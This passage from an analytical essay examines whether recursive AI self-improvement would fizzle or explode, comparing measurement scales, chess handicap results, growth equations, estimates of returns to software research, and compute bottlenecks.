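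Lewis suggests that this could explain why both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon seemed to accelerate in 2024. Benchmarks released in 2024 or later separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many test the multi-step reasoning that the new models were built for. METR's test combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and the longer tasks probably also separate models more sharply. A model improving at a steady rate would appear to speed up as it moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, because real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

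Lewis's objection to reading time horizons literally is less convincing. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that one release would have added more than all earlier AI research combined, which Lewis finds absurd. But the same is true of anything that more than doubles, including computing power, and nobody thinks it absurd that the latest doubling of the world's computing capacity added more than all the previous ones. The example shows that time horizons clash with our intuitions about ability, but intuition is a poor guide to the size of such differences.

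A better argument is that the exponential growth in time horizons may come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. Studies of test-takers find that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the question. If so, models that improve steadily at handling harder tasks would show exponentially growing time horizons.

Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, shares most of these worries but trusts time horizons more, because hours of work exist independently of the test. The *ADELE technical blog* describes an attempt at a better scale, in which Zhou and colleagues define a set of basic capabilities in advance instead of extracting them from existing benchmarks. This could keep the scale's meaning from drifting, but someone would still have to show that equal steps on it are equal in any other sense.

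### Handicaps

Board games offer a measure that doesn't rely on winning percentages: how large a handicap the stronger player can give and still score 50%. Players described chess strength this way in the mid-nineteenth century. Labelle fitted a formula to estimates and match results to convert between the two scales:

Elo points per pawn = 26.59 · e^(R/1020)

| Rating | Elo points per pawn | Value of a 70-point gain |
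|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 71 | 1.0 pawn |
| 2000 | 189 | 0.4 pawns |
| 2800 | 414 | 0.2 pawns |
| 3600 | 907 | 0.1 pawns |

The same gain in Elo points is thus worth fewer pawns as players get stronger. The same is true of handicap stones in Go. Labelle collects estimates that a stone is worth about 50 Elo points for typical club players and 300 for professionals, and most guesses place perfect play only about three stones above the best professionals. Measuring progress in handicaps makes it look slower than Elo does, while exponentiating the ratings, as Felten's critics wanted, makes it look faster.

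Recent results against humans don't fit this picture, though. Adding up Labelle's formula from a rating of 2500 to 3600 gives an advantage of 2.2 pawns, and even an infinitely high rating would be worth only 3.3 pawns against a 2500-rated grandmaster. A rook is conventionally worth five pawns, yet Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the project's program now beats grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games when it starts without a rook. In blitz, a human needs to be close to International Master strength (the title below grandmaster) to break even when the program starts without its queen.

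This progress was fast. In February 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the rating of the version that plays without a rook between 2300 and 2500. More search compute can't be the main reason for the progress. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the programs run on graphics cards in home computers, and that in one blitz challenge the program averaged only one to two seconds per move.

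The gains seem to come from learning how humans make mistakes. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* explains that the networks trained against programs that imitate human players. It adds, with some uncertainty, that until recently the program played worse when it searched more than about 1,000 positions, because it abandoned its own traps after finding the correct reply, which a human opponent would often have missed.

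Handicaps therefore measure how well a program exploits a particular kind of opponent, rather than ordinary chess skill. They also depend on how long the human has to think. Handicaps may be the more relevant measure of whether superior ability can overcome inferior resources. Programs have recently improved a great deal on this measure, while ordinary ratings near the top have risen slowly.

### Time, money and research

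Lewis considers money the least bad measure of AI progress, because people care about it directly. But prices also depend on competition. The best footballers run only slightly faster than other professionals but earn many times as much, because small advantages decide who wins. Steep growth in revenue could likewise come from a small lead in capability. Extrapolating from revenue is also no safer than extrapolating from benchmark scores. One reader of Lewis's post noted that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, the company would match the rest of the world economy in about three years.

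Time saved is more relevant to a theory of takeoff, but it is hard to measure and only loosely related to test results. Lewis notes that while METR's time horizon rose from about one hour to five, the effect of AI on software developers in METR's studies went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speedup of about 20%, with many caveats. The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its test participants on tasks from METR's own code.

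For self-improvement, research is the output that matters most. Grace wanted to know how much improvement a year of an intelligent person's work produces, but found that records seldom show how much work went into a result. The value of greater accuracy also varies within research. A system that is right one time in a hundred may already be very useful if its ideas are easy to test, whereas an autopilot that is right 99 times in a hundred is useless.

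### Which questions about takeoff depend on the scale

Some questions have the same answer on every scale that ranks systems in the same order. They include whether AI has overtaken the best humans at a task, how many months passed between two levels of performance, and how much computing power a software improvement is worth. To judge whether a takeoff was fast, people would only need to agree on where it started and ended, and measure the time between.

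The choice of unit also has little effect on whether growth becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes this from growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. If a quantity grows without limit as a date approaches, its logarithm also grows without limit as that same date approaches. But taking one or two logarithms can turn the second kind of growth into exponential or even linear growth.

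Claims that capability is accelerating, that one model was a bigger leap than another, or that AI is halfway to some goal make sense only if one scale for measuring capability is the correct one. The same is true of the claim that returns to intelligence diminish, unless it specifies which output is being measured.

The sceptics' argument from chess depends on the choice of scale. Suppose an AI system's research skill rises by 70 points on an Elo-like scale with each doubling of computing power. If every 70 points add a fixed amount to the speed of research, ten doublings add ten times that amount. If research speed instead grows in proportion to the odds of beating a fixed opponent, ten doublings multiply it by 56. Chess results and definitions of skill are equally consistent with both, so choosing between them requires measuring how much faster research goes when the researchers, human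 or machine, get better.

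## What happens when the gains are reinvested

The sceptics' argument is about what a fixed gain does when an AI system repeatedly puts it back into research. The LessWrong post *The Curve of Capability* presents their premise, a constant gain per doubling, as a general rule. It compares two memory upgrades to a personal computer. One added four thousand times as much memory as the other, but each doubled the computer's memory and gave about the same benefit.

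Yudkowsky and Felten each turned this premise into a formula. The formulas give different results, and small changes to their assumptions lead to anything from stagnation to explosive growth.

### The fizzle

Yudkowsky gives the following argument that AI self-improvement would fizzle out. Most interesting tasks in computer science have logarithmic returns to computing power, because the number of possibilities is vast and the easy discoveries run out quickly. An AI that invests work w in improving itself therefore gets a return of log w. If it reinvests that return, it gets log(w + log w), then log(w + log(w + log w)), and so on.

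Suppose w is 1,000. With natural logarithms, the first return is 6.9078, and the second and third are both 6.9146 to four decimal places. Reinvestment raises the return by 0.1%, and further rounds add almost nothing.

In the scenario for this formula, people build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it achieves much less than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. Millions of copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one, so they aren't worth their cost. Chip companies stop building new factories because faster chips are hardly more useful than the old ones. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he knew of nobody who had defended this view seriously and at length. He added that people who expect nothing interesting to happen may see no reason to write a paper about it.

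The returns converge because each round adds only the latest return to the original 1,000. An AI that kept all its earlier gains would have 1,006.9 after one round and 1,013.8 after two. After 1,000 rounds it would have about 9,400, and each further round would add 9.1 instead of 6.9, so its growth would be slow but would not level off. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't produce Yudkowsky's version of the fizzle, which also requires the AI to lose most of its gains.

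### Felten's equation

Felten's version lets the gains accumulate. In his second post on CITP's blog, he applies the chess pattern to machine design, with a machine's intelligence as the input and its performance at designing other machines as the output. With I for intelligence and T for time,

dI/dt ∝ log I, so that I grows like T · log T

Under this formula, intelligence rises by a factor of 2.2 between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000. Linear growth would double it, so the feedback adds very little.

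Felten finds it very plausible that machine design works this way, given what computer scientists know about how much more they can achieve with more computing power, but he doesn't claim to be certain. He concludes that Good was wrong to call the explosion unquestionable, and that people who expect one have to explain why machine design would be different.

The equation measures design performance by the amount of intelligence a machine adds per year, an assumption that the chess results don't support. Under this assumption, a machine with an intelligence of one million would add only twice as much per year as a machine with an intelligence of 1,000, so its intelligence would grow 500 times more slowly in percentage terms.

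Engineers' improvements often come as percentages instead. A trick that removes a tenth of a program's work does so whether the computer is slow or fast. According to Felten's own post, computing power grew by 60% a year for decades, or about ten-billion-fold in total. If engineers had added the same amount every 18 months as they did in the first 18, it would have grown only about 34-fold in that time. This is a good reason to try other equations, though it doesn't refute Felten's conclusion, because the number of engineers also rose.

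### Three models with one researcher

Let E be effective compute, and let capability be log E, so that every doubling of E adds the same amount of capability. This is the sceptics' premise, and it holds in all the models below. The models differ in how a given amount of capability affects research.

**Research adds a fixed amount.** Each unit of capability adds a fixed amount to E per year:

dE/dt = c · log E

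This is Felten's equation with E in place of I, and the constant c sets the pace. E grows only slightly faster than linearly, and capability grows roughly as the logarithm of time.

**Research adds a fixed percentage.** Each unit of capability now adds a fixed percentage to E per year:

dE/dt = c · E · log E

Dividing both sides by E gives the growth rate of E on the left, which is also the rate at which log E rises. Capability therefore grows at a rate proportional to its current level, which makes its growth exponential and the growth of E faster than exponential.

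**Research adds a percentage, but ideas get harder to find.** Suppose the difficulty of each further percentage gain rises as a power of E:

dE/dt = c · E^(1−b) · log E

With b = 0.2, each doubling of E makes the next percentage gain about 15% harder. Raising capability from 10 to 11 units makes the researcher only 10% better. Difficulty grows faster than skill, so the growth rate falls towards zero.

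The table starts each model at a capability of 10, measured in doublings, with E doubling at a rate of once a year.

| Years | Fixed amount | Fixed percentage | Ideas get harder (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 12.7 | 20 | 16 |
| 14 | 13.7 | 41 | 20 |
| 21 | 14.3 | 82 | 23 |

When ideas get harder, growth slows but never stops. At a capability of 40, the next doubling would take about 16 years. Changing the arbitrary starting value of 10 would change the numbers but not the long-run pattern.

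### When better software runs more researchers

All three models have a single researcher who gets more skilled. But if the researcher is a program, making it twice as efficient also lets the same computers run twice as many copies.

Economists have a standard equation for research that covers this case. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes it from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones and applies it to software:

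growth rate of efficiency = constant × (research effort)^a × (efficiency)^(−b)

The exponent a is the return to research effort. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate some of one another's work, a is below 1. The exponent b again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

On fixed hardware, all growth in E comes from better software, and the number of copies grows in proportion to E. Putting E in place of both effort and efficiency gives

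dE/dt = c · E^(1+a−b)

This leaves out the researchers' rising skill, log E, which grows more slowly than any positive power of E and would only speed up progress. The outcome depends on whether a is larger than b. Each time E doubles, the added research effort speeds up progress by a factor of 2^a and the harder ideas slow it down by a factor of 2^b, so each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before.

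Each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the previous one if a − b is 0.2, and 1.15 times as long if a − b is −0.2. The table shows the total time in years if the first doubling takes one year.

| Doublings of E | a − b = 0.2 | a − b = 0 | a − b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| 30 | 7.6 | 30 | 424 |

With a − b at 0.2, the total never exceeds 7.7 years however many doublings there are, so E becomes infinite at 7.7 years. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten found it hard to see how AI progress could be a true mathematical singularity. Nothing real can become infinite, and physical limits would certainly stop the process earlier, so the model is useful only for what happens before they do.

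Suppose each doubling adds 70 points on an Elo-like scale of research skill. In the explosive case, the first 700 points take 5.8 years, the next 700 take 17 months and the 700 after that take just over four months. The gain per doubling stays the same, but the doublings come faster because there are more researchers, not because each researcher is much better.

This is the main weakness of the argument from chess. Capability grows with the logarithm of computing power in all these models, yet their results range from barely faster than linear growth to an explosion. We can't infer which model is right from a constant gain per doubling, because the result depends on how quickly the doublings arrive.

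### Acceleration and speed

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the same loop with hardware held constant. In that model, progress accelerates if and only if r, the returns to research, is greater than 1. In the notation above, r is a/b, so this is the same condition as a > b.

The model has a separate setting for how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research. This setting matters because an accelerating process can still be slow. With a − b at 0.2, the explosion would take 77 years if the first doubling took ten years, and less than eight months if the first doubling took one month.

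Yudkowsky makes a similar point with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it could not sustain itself without the small share of neutrons that were released after a delay. If the immediately released neutrons alone had produced the same ratio, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI system that has to wait for new chip factories is like the slow reaction, while one that can rewrite its own software is closer to the fast one.

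#### Do more copies help?

Sceptics can reply that extra copies add very little. If a million von Neumanns achieve only logarithmically more than one, then a is effectively zero, and growth slows to a stop even if ideas get harder to find only slowly. The prediction that growth fizzles therefore depends on weak returns to both the number of researchers and computing power. Chess experiments on search compute can't test the returns to researchers, because they don't measure how well researchers work together.

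Yudkowsky also expects extra copies to be the least valuable use of computing power. Ten people working for ten years usually achieve more than a hundred people working for one year. He thinks larger or faster minds would help more than extra copies, and better-designed minds would help most.

Yudkowsky illustrates the effect of speed with Moore's law, which he takes to mean that computing speed doubles every 18 months. If the researchers ran on these computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. This is the last model with a − b equal to 1. He doesn't believe the figures or think this scenario matters much in practice, because he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed. He uses it to show that research should go considerably faster when its results speed up the researchers.

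#### How narrow is the middle?

Steady exponential growth requires a and b to be exactly equal. Yudkowsky calls such a case, between the fizzle and the explosion, "intelligence combustion": AI joins a world economy that already grows exponentially, and growth gradually speeds up without running away. He tentatively attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expects any self-improving AI either to get stuck or to break through, with only a narrow border between the two.

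The equation supports him only in the very long run. If a − b were 0.02, each doubling would take 98.6% as long as the one before. After 20 doublings, a millionfold increase in E, a doubling would still take about three-quarters as long as the first. People living through this would see nearly steady exponential growth, and physical limits might end it before the acceleration became obvious. For a fairly wide range of values, neither "fizzle" nor "explosion" is a good description.

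The models also simplify by assuming constant exponents. In his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky doubts that any mathematics can predict the course of a takeoff quantitatively, because real progress includes sudden jumps, bottlenecks and insights. The models are better for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting dates.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is the premise that the improvements in Good's argument don't shrink from one machine to the next. Under this premise, a system 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a system at least 10% more intelligent than itself. At 10% per generation, intelligence reaches 100 times its starting level after 49 generations.

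Whether the thesis is true depends on the scale. Suppose each machine can design a successor with twice its own effective compute. Measured by E, every generation is 100% better than the last, and the thesis holds. Measured by log E, the same machines might score 10, 11, 12 and 13, so the improvements shrink from 10% to 9% to 8% and the thesis fails. Chalmers recognises this problem and limits his argument to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence, but people may have different intuitions about how far apart two systems are.

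Even if the thesis holds, generations of equal length may produce only exponential growth. An explosion requires the generations to get shorter or the improvements to get larger.

Chalmers concedes that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but argues that small differences between designers can have enormous effects. He takes Alan Turing's design ability to be only slightly greater than an average person's, and says this difference led to the computer, where an average person would have designed nothing important.

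The philosopher David Thorstad makes two objections to this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). First, it comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Even if returns were high then, they could fall later, and an intelligence explosion needs them to stay high through many rounds. Second, intelligence is not the same as the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, so they aren't evidence that better designers produce better designers.

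Both objections are sound, and the Turing example gives the thesis very little support. But Chalmers only needs proportionality to last long enough to produce a system far beyond human level, for example through the 49 generations above. Thorstad sets a high bar for the hypothesis he rejects, defining it as growth by several orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate.

#### Thorstad's case against fast growth

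Thorstad also argues that research productivity falls because of the problems themselves, not the people working on them. Researchers solve the easy problems first, much as someone fishing in a pond catches the easy fish first, so even a better researcher is left with harder ones. Even a small decline in productivity therefore becomes large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

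Difficulty does compound, but research effort does too. With b at 0.2, thirty doublings of E make each percentage gain 64 times as hard to find. If a is 0.4, the extra copies make research 4,096 times as fast over the same thirty doublings, so growth is 64 times as fast as at the start. A small b therefore doesn't prevent an explosion. Thorstad would need to show that b is larger than a.

Another of Thorstad's arguments starts, like Felten's, from Thompson and colleagues' results for chess, Go and other fields. He concludes that intelligence grows at most linearly while computing power grows exponentially. Exponential growth in intelligence would then require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. He adds that anyone who thinks intelligence is proportional to hardware must accept that computers became 33 million times as intelligent between 1972 and 2022, because the number of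 transistors in the best circuits rose by that factor.

The requirement follows from the premise, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. If research adds a fixed percentage, the logarithm of effective compute grows exponentially. If a exceeds b, it grows even faster. Thorstad is right that these are strong assumptions and that past growth in hardware doesn't establish them.

### Trends made by unchanging brains

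Yudkowsky objects to extending past trends at all. Human brains have stayed essentially the same throughout recorded history, and they produced all of its technological progress. Researchers used faster computers but couldn't use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains. A graph of progress over time therefore shows how quickly those brains solved a series of problems, and faster or better researchers would probably have produced a steeper one.

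Yudkowsky draws on a warning by the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the US Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the relationship changed. Lucas concluded that a model should describe the causes behind a pattern, because the pattern may not survive a change in policy. Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to Moore's law. Minds running a million times as fast as ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and he sees no reason why they should still need 18 months to double the speed of computers.

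Hanson is more cautious about such reasoning because quantities like the "difficulty" of a problem are easy to invent. He wants to see them work on familiar cases before anyone uses them to predict unfamiliar ones, and he prefers to extend measured growth rates. Yudkowsky replies that this leaves too much choice about which history to extend. The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose the transitions to farming and industry, and their forecasts differed.

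Yudkowsky's objection applies more to the yearly rise in chess ratings than to the gain from doubling a program's speed. The rise of about 50 Elo points a year depended on how quickly human programmers and chip designers worked, so it could change completely if AI did their jobs. The gain from doubling a fixed program's speed doesn't depend on who built the computer. Better researchers could only change that gain by writing a different program. The objection therefore weakens forecasts based on dates more than it weakens the sceptics' premise about diminishing returns.

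Yudkowsky argues that if research were hard enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, human engineers should have made slower than exponential progress in computing. It would be a strange coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just as AI systems began to design them.

This inference works only if research effort stayed constant, and it didn't. In Jones's equation, exponential growth in effort produces exponential progress in the long run even when b is larger than a:

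growth rate of efficiency = (a / b) × growth rate of effort

For example, if a is 0.6, b is 0.8 and effort grows by 8% a year, efficiency grows by 6% a year indefinitely. If the researchers were instead programs whose number depended on their own efficiency, progress would slow. A long exponential trend could therefore be followed by a fizzle without any sudden increase in difficulty.

The useful evidence is the ratio between the growth of computing power and the growth of the investment behind it. Yudkowsky notes that computing power grew faster. Thorstad reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which implies about four doublings of research effort if progress was steady. If hardware doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over the same period. Ideas got harder to find, but on these figures computing power still grew much faster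 than research effort. A takeoff driven by software would depend on the same ratio for software.

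## Measured returns to research, and the limit set by experiments

In the semiconductor figures, computing power doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. The same ratio for software, called the returns to research or r (a/b in the growth equation), is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Self-improvement on fixed hardware accelerates only if r is above 1.

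Estimates of r come from the record of human research. The simplest method divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, accept the method for rough calculations but warn that it can be badly wrong unless both quantities have grown steadily for a long time. A young field may improve quickly for years because the easy ideas are still available, and the method then overestimates the returns.

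Research effort is also hard to define. In computer chess it could mean the people working on the leading programs, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrower group starts small and grows much faster than the wider one, so counting only the narrower group gives a lower r.

Data on the whole US economy give only a weak estimate of r. Using annual figures from 1948 to 2014, Erdil and colleagues estimated it at about 0.25, but productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together that the data could not rule out that the number of researchers made no difference.

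### Stockfish

Of the software fields that Erdil and colleagues studied, computer chess has the best data. They used 255 measurements of Stockfish's progress between 2013 and 2024. For research effort, they took the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the network of computers on which developers try out changes to the program. They converted Elo gains into equivalent computing power:

efficiency gain = e^(Elo gain / 143)

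This makes a doubling of efficiency worth 99 points. They then fitted the growth equation with a random term that allows for sudden jumps, because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when it began using a neural network to score positions.

The estimated r was 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The fitted exponents were 0.39 for a and 0.48 for b. If research effort grew in step with efficiency, progress would slow very gradually, with each doubling taking about 6% longer than the one before and the eleventh taking 1.8 times as long as the first. The estimate is only a little more than one standard error below 1, so the data don't rule out acceleration.

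Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the growth rates would have given an r of 2.4. In the fitted model, however, most of that efficiency growth was temporary, because with an r of 0.825, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run.

The estimate of r also depends on how many Elo points each doubling of computing power adds. The Stockfish tests described earlier gave about 131 points per doubling in fast games and 73 in slower ones. Using 131 instead of 99 would lower r to 0.62, and using 73 would raise it to 1.12. r equals 1 at about 82 points per doubling.

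This weakens the sceptics' argument from chess. If a doubling of computing power adds fewer points, an old program needs more doublings to match a better one. A given rise in Stockfish's rating then counts as more doublings of efficiency, which raises r. So a small gain per doubling is not evidence that research has low returns.

Fishtest measures experiments rather than programmers, so the Stockfish estimate mainly shows what more testing achieves. It gives little evidence of what extra programmers would achieve with the same number of tests. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, which would make the tests partly a result of progress as well as a cause. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

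### Other kinds of software

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement, so they measured research effort by the number of authors publishing on the subject and combined the data with a broad initial guess about r. The guess had a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37. The interval for chess in the table comes from the standard error.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
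|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 2013–2024 | about 1½ years | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Boolean satisfiability | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only chess has a central estimate below 1, and only Boolean satisfiability has an interval entirely above 1. The satisfiability figure is weaker than its interval suggests, because it rests on a paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and on the usual assumption that hardware doubles every two years. The figure for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, measures how much practice a program needs instead of how much computing power.

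The intervals also assume that the growth equation is correct and that the number of authors is a good measure of effort. One rate of improvement per field is not enough to check either assumption.

### Forethought's case for an explosion

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the same evidence favours acceleration. In a software intelligence explosion, software would improve faster and faster while the stock of hardware stayed fixed. It would start when AI systems can do every task in AI research.

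Research effort would jump at first, because the computers that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Forethought expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first such systems might need far more computing power per task than this estimate assumes, but better software would soon reduce the amount they need. Whether progress would keep accelerating after the jump depends on r.

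Forethought considers computer vision, where the estimate is 1.4, more relevant to modern AI than the other four fields. It also makes a rough estimate for algorithms in general. Their efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Forethought then adjusts r upward for two reasons. Developers can improve a model after its main training, for example with better prompts or tools, and these gains multiply those from better training. New software also gives models abilities that no measure of efficiency captures. Each adjustment might double r, and the resulting best guess is between 1 and 4.

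The case for the upper part of that range is weak. The estimate of 4 comes from dividing growth rates, the method that gave a figure almost three times too high for Stockfish. The two adjustments are in a sensible direction, but their size is a matter of judgement. The computer vision estimate also concerns the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one.

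Forethought also makes a large downward adjustment, because computing power grew throughout the periods behind these estimates. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more computing power for experiments. Each new scale of hardware may also have made new easy improvements available, as the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales suggests. With hardware fixed, the best guess for r falls to between 0.5 and 2, so both acceleration and slowdown are plausible.

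r can't stay above 1 forever, because software on a given machine can only improve so far. Forethought sees no reason for this limit to lie just above human ability. The first AI systems able to automate research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient learning is possible.

### When experiments can't keep up

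AI researchers usually test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a released model. A million automated researchers sharing the same computers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

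Economists describe this kind of constraint with a production function in which one input can only partly replace another:

speed of progress = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the computing power for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, both set to 1 today. The weight α measures the importance of computing power at the starting point, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace it. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α · L^(1−α), and enough labour can achieve any speed. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the speed approaches a ceiling.

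For example, take α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, and keep K at 1. With unlimited labour, the second term disappears and the ceiling is

0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32

Progress could then be at most 32 times as fast as today, no matter how many researchers there were or how clever they became. The table gives the speed for smaller increases in labour.

| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
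| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

A ceiling on speed also ends the acceleration. Once extra labour no longer helps, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find.

Epoch AI used this argument against a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's example of American manufacturing, where the measured ease of replacing machines with workers corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that constraints this strong would stop the explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold, but acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research.

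#### The replies

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. Those figures come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. Studies over longer periods find values of ρ closer to 0, perhaps because firms reorganise their work to suit whichever they have more of. AI researchers that think very quickly might reorganise theirs within days or weeks.

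The manufacturing figures also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas an intelligence explosion would make the researchers smarter and faster too. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the median one. Their median answer was six times. These are informed guesses about a situation none of them has seen, but skill plausibly matters more in research than on a production line.

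Davidson's best argument is that experiments need less computing power as software improves. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments, which the objection treats as fixed, would then grow along with the number of researchers.

This helps only if experiments on small models reveal what works on large ones. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of possible near-full-scale experiments fell over the past decade. Algorithms kept improving anyway. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

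Josephson replies that "small" experiments have become large. A leading company's modest test may use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more computing power than similar tests used a few years ago. Some improvements barely show up in models below a certain size. For example, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, seemed to offer little when researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it on small models. It became important once models were large enough for memory to be a problem.

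The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is some evidence for both sides. Its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Good algorithms evidently made up for a large shortage of hardware. But Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at large scale.

Davidson's point about the past decade shows that progress doesn't require a constant supply of full-scale experiments. But companies had more computing power for medium-sized experiments every year, so the decade doesn't show what happens when computing power stops growing. Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative price of researchers and computing power to estimate directly how well one replaces the other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

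#### How much weight computing power has

The ceiling depends on α as well as ρ. Davidson sets α at 0.5 throughout, but gives no evidence for that value. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the weight of each input should match its share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If computing power is the other two-thirds and ρ is still −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6. A company that spends a larger share on computing power would have an even lower ceiling.

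Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible, given how much unlimited talent could do to design better experiments, stop failing ones early and remove waste. He therefore places ρ between −0.2 and 0. With computing power at two-thirds of the total, even a ρ of −0.2 would put the ceiling below 10, so his judgement would require ρ to be closer to 0. That judgement may be right, but his argument depends mostly on it.

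Despite these constraints, he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%. He defines this explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

#### Other bottlenecks

Uneven progress could end an acceleration early even with plenty of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part accounts for half the cost, making one free only halves the total. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Growth would then speed up only temporarily, unless AI also learned to improve the remaining part.

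Training also takes time, often several months for a leading model. Forethought thinks this would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut the training time to a third and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. It is uncertain whether models would improve enough with each shorter run.

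### Signs of feedback in 2026

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues used the available data to estimate whether the feedback loop could already sustain itself. They multiplied three quantities:

r × (gain in research productivity per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency)

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power.

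They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research both seemed to triple each year. For the last quantity, they used 6.5 index points per 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The product then exceeds 1 if each index point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual figure at about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

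A doubling of efficiency therefore makes research about 1.5 times as productive, but research would have to become twice as productive to keep up with the growing difficulty. By this estimate, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger implies a much larger shortfall.

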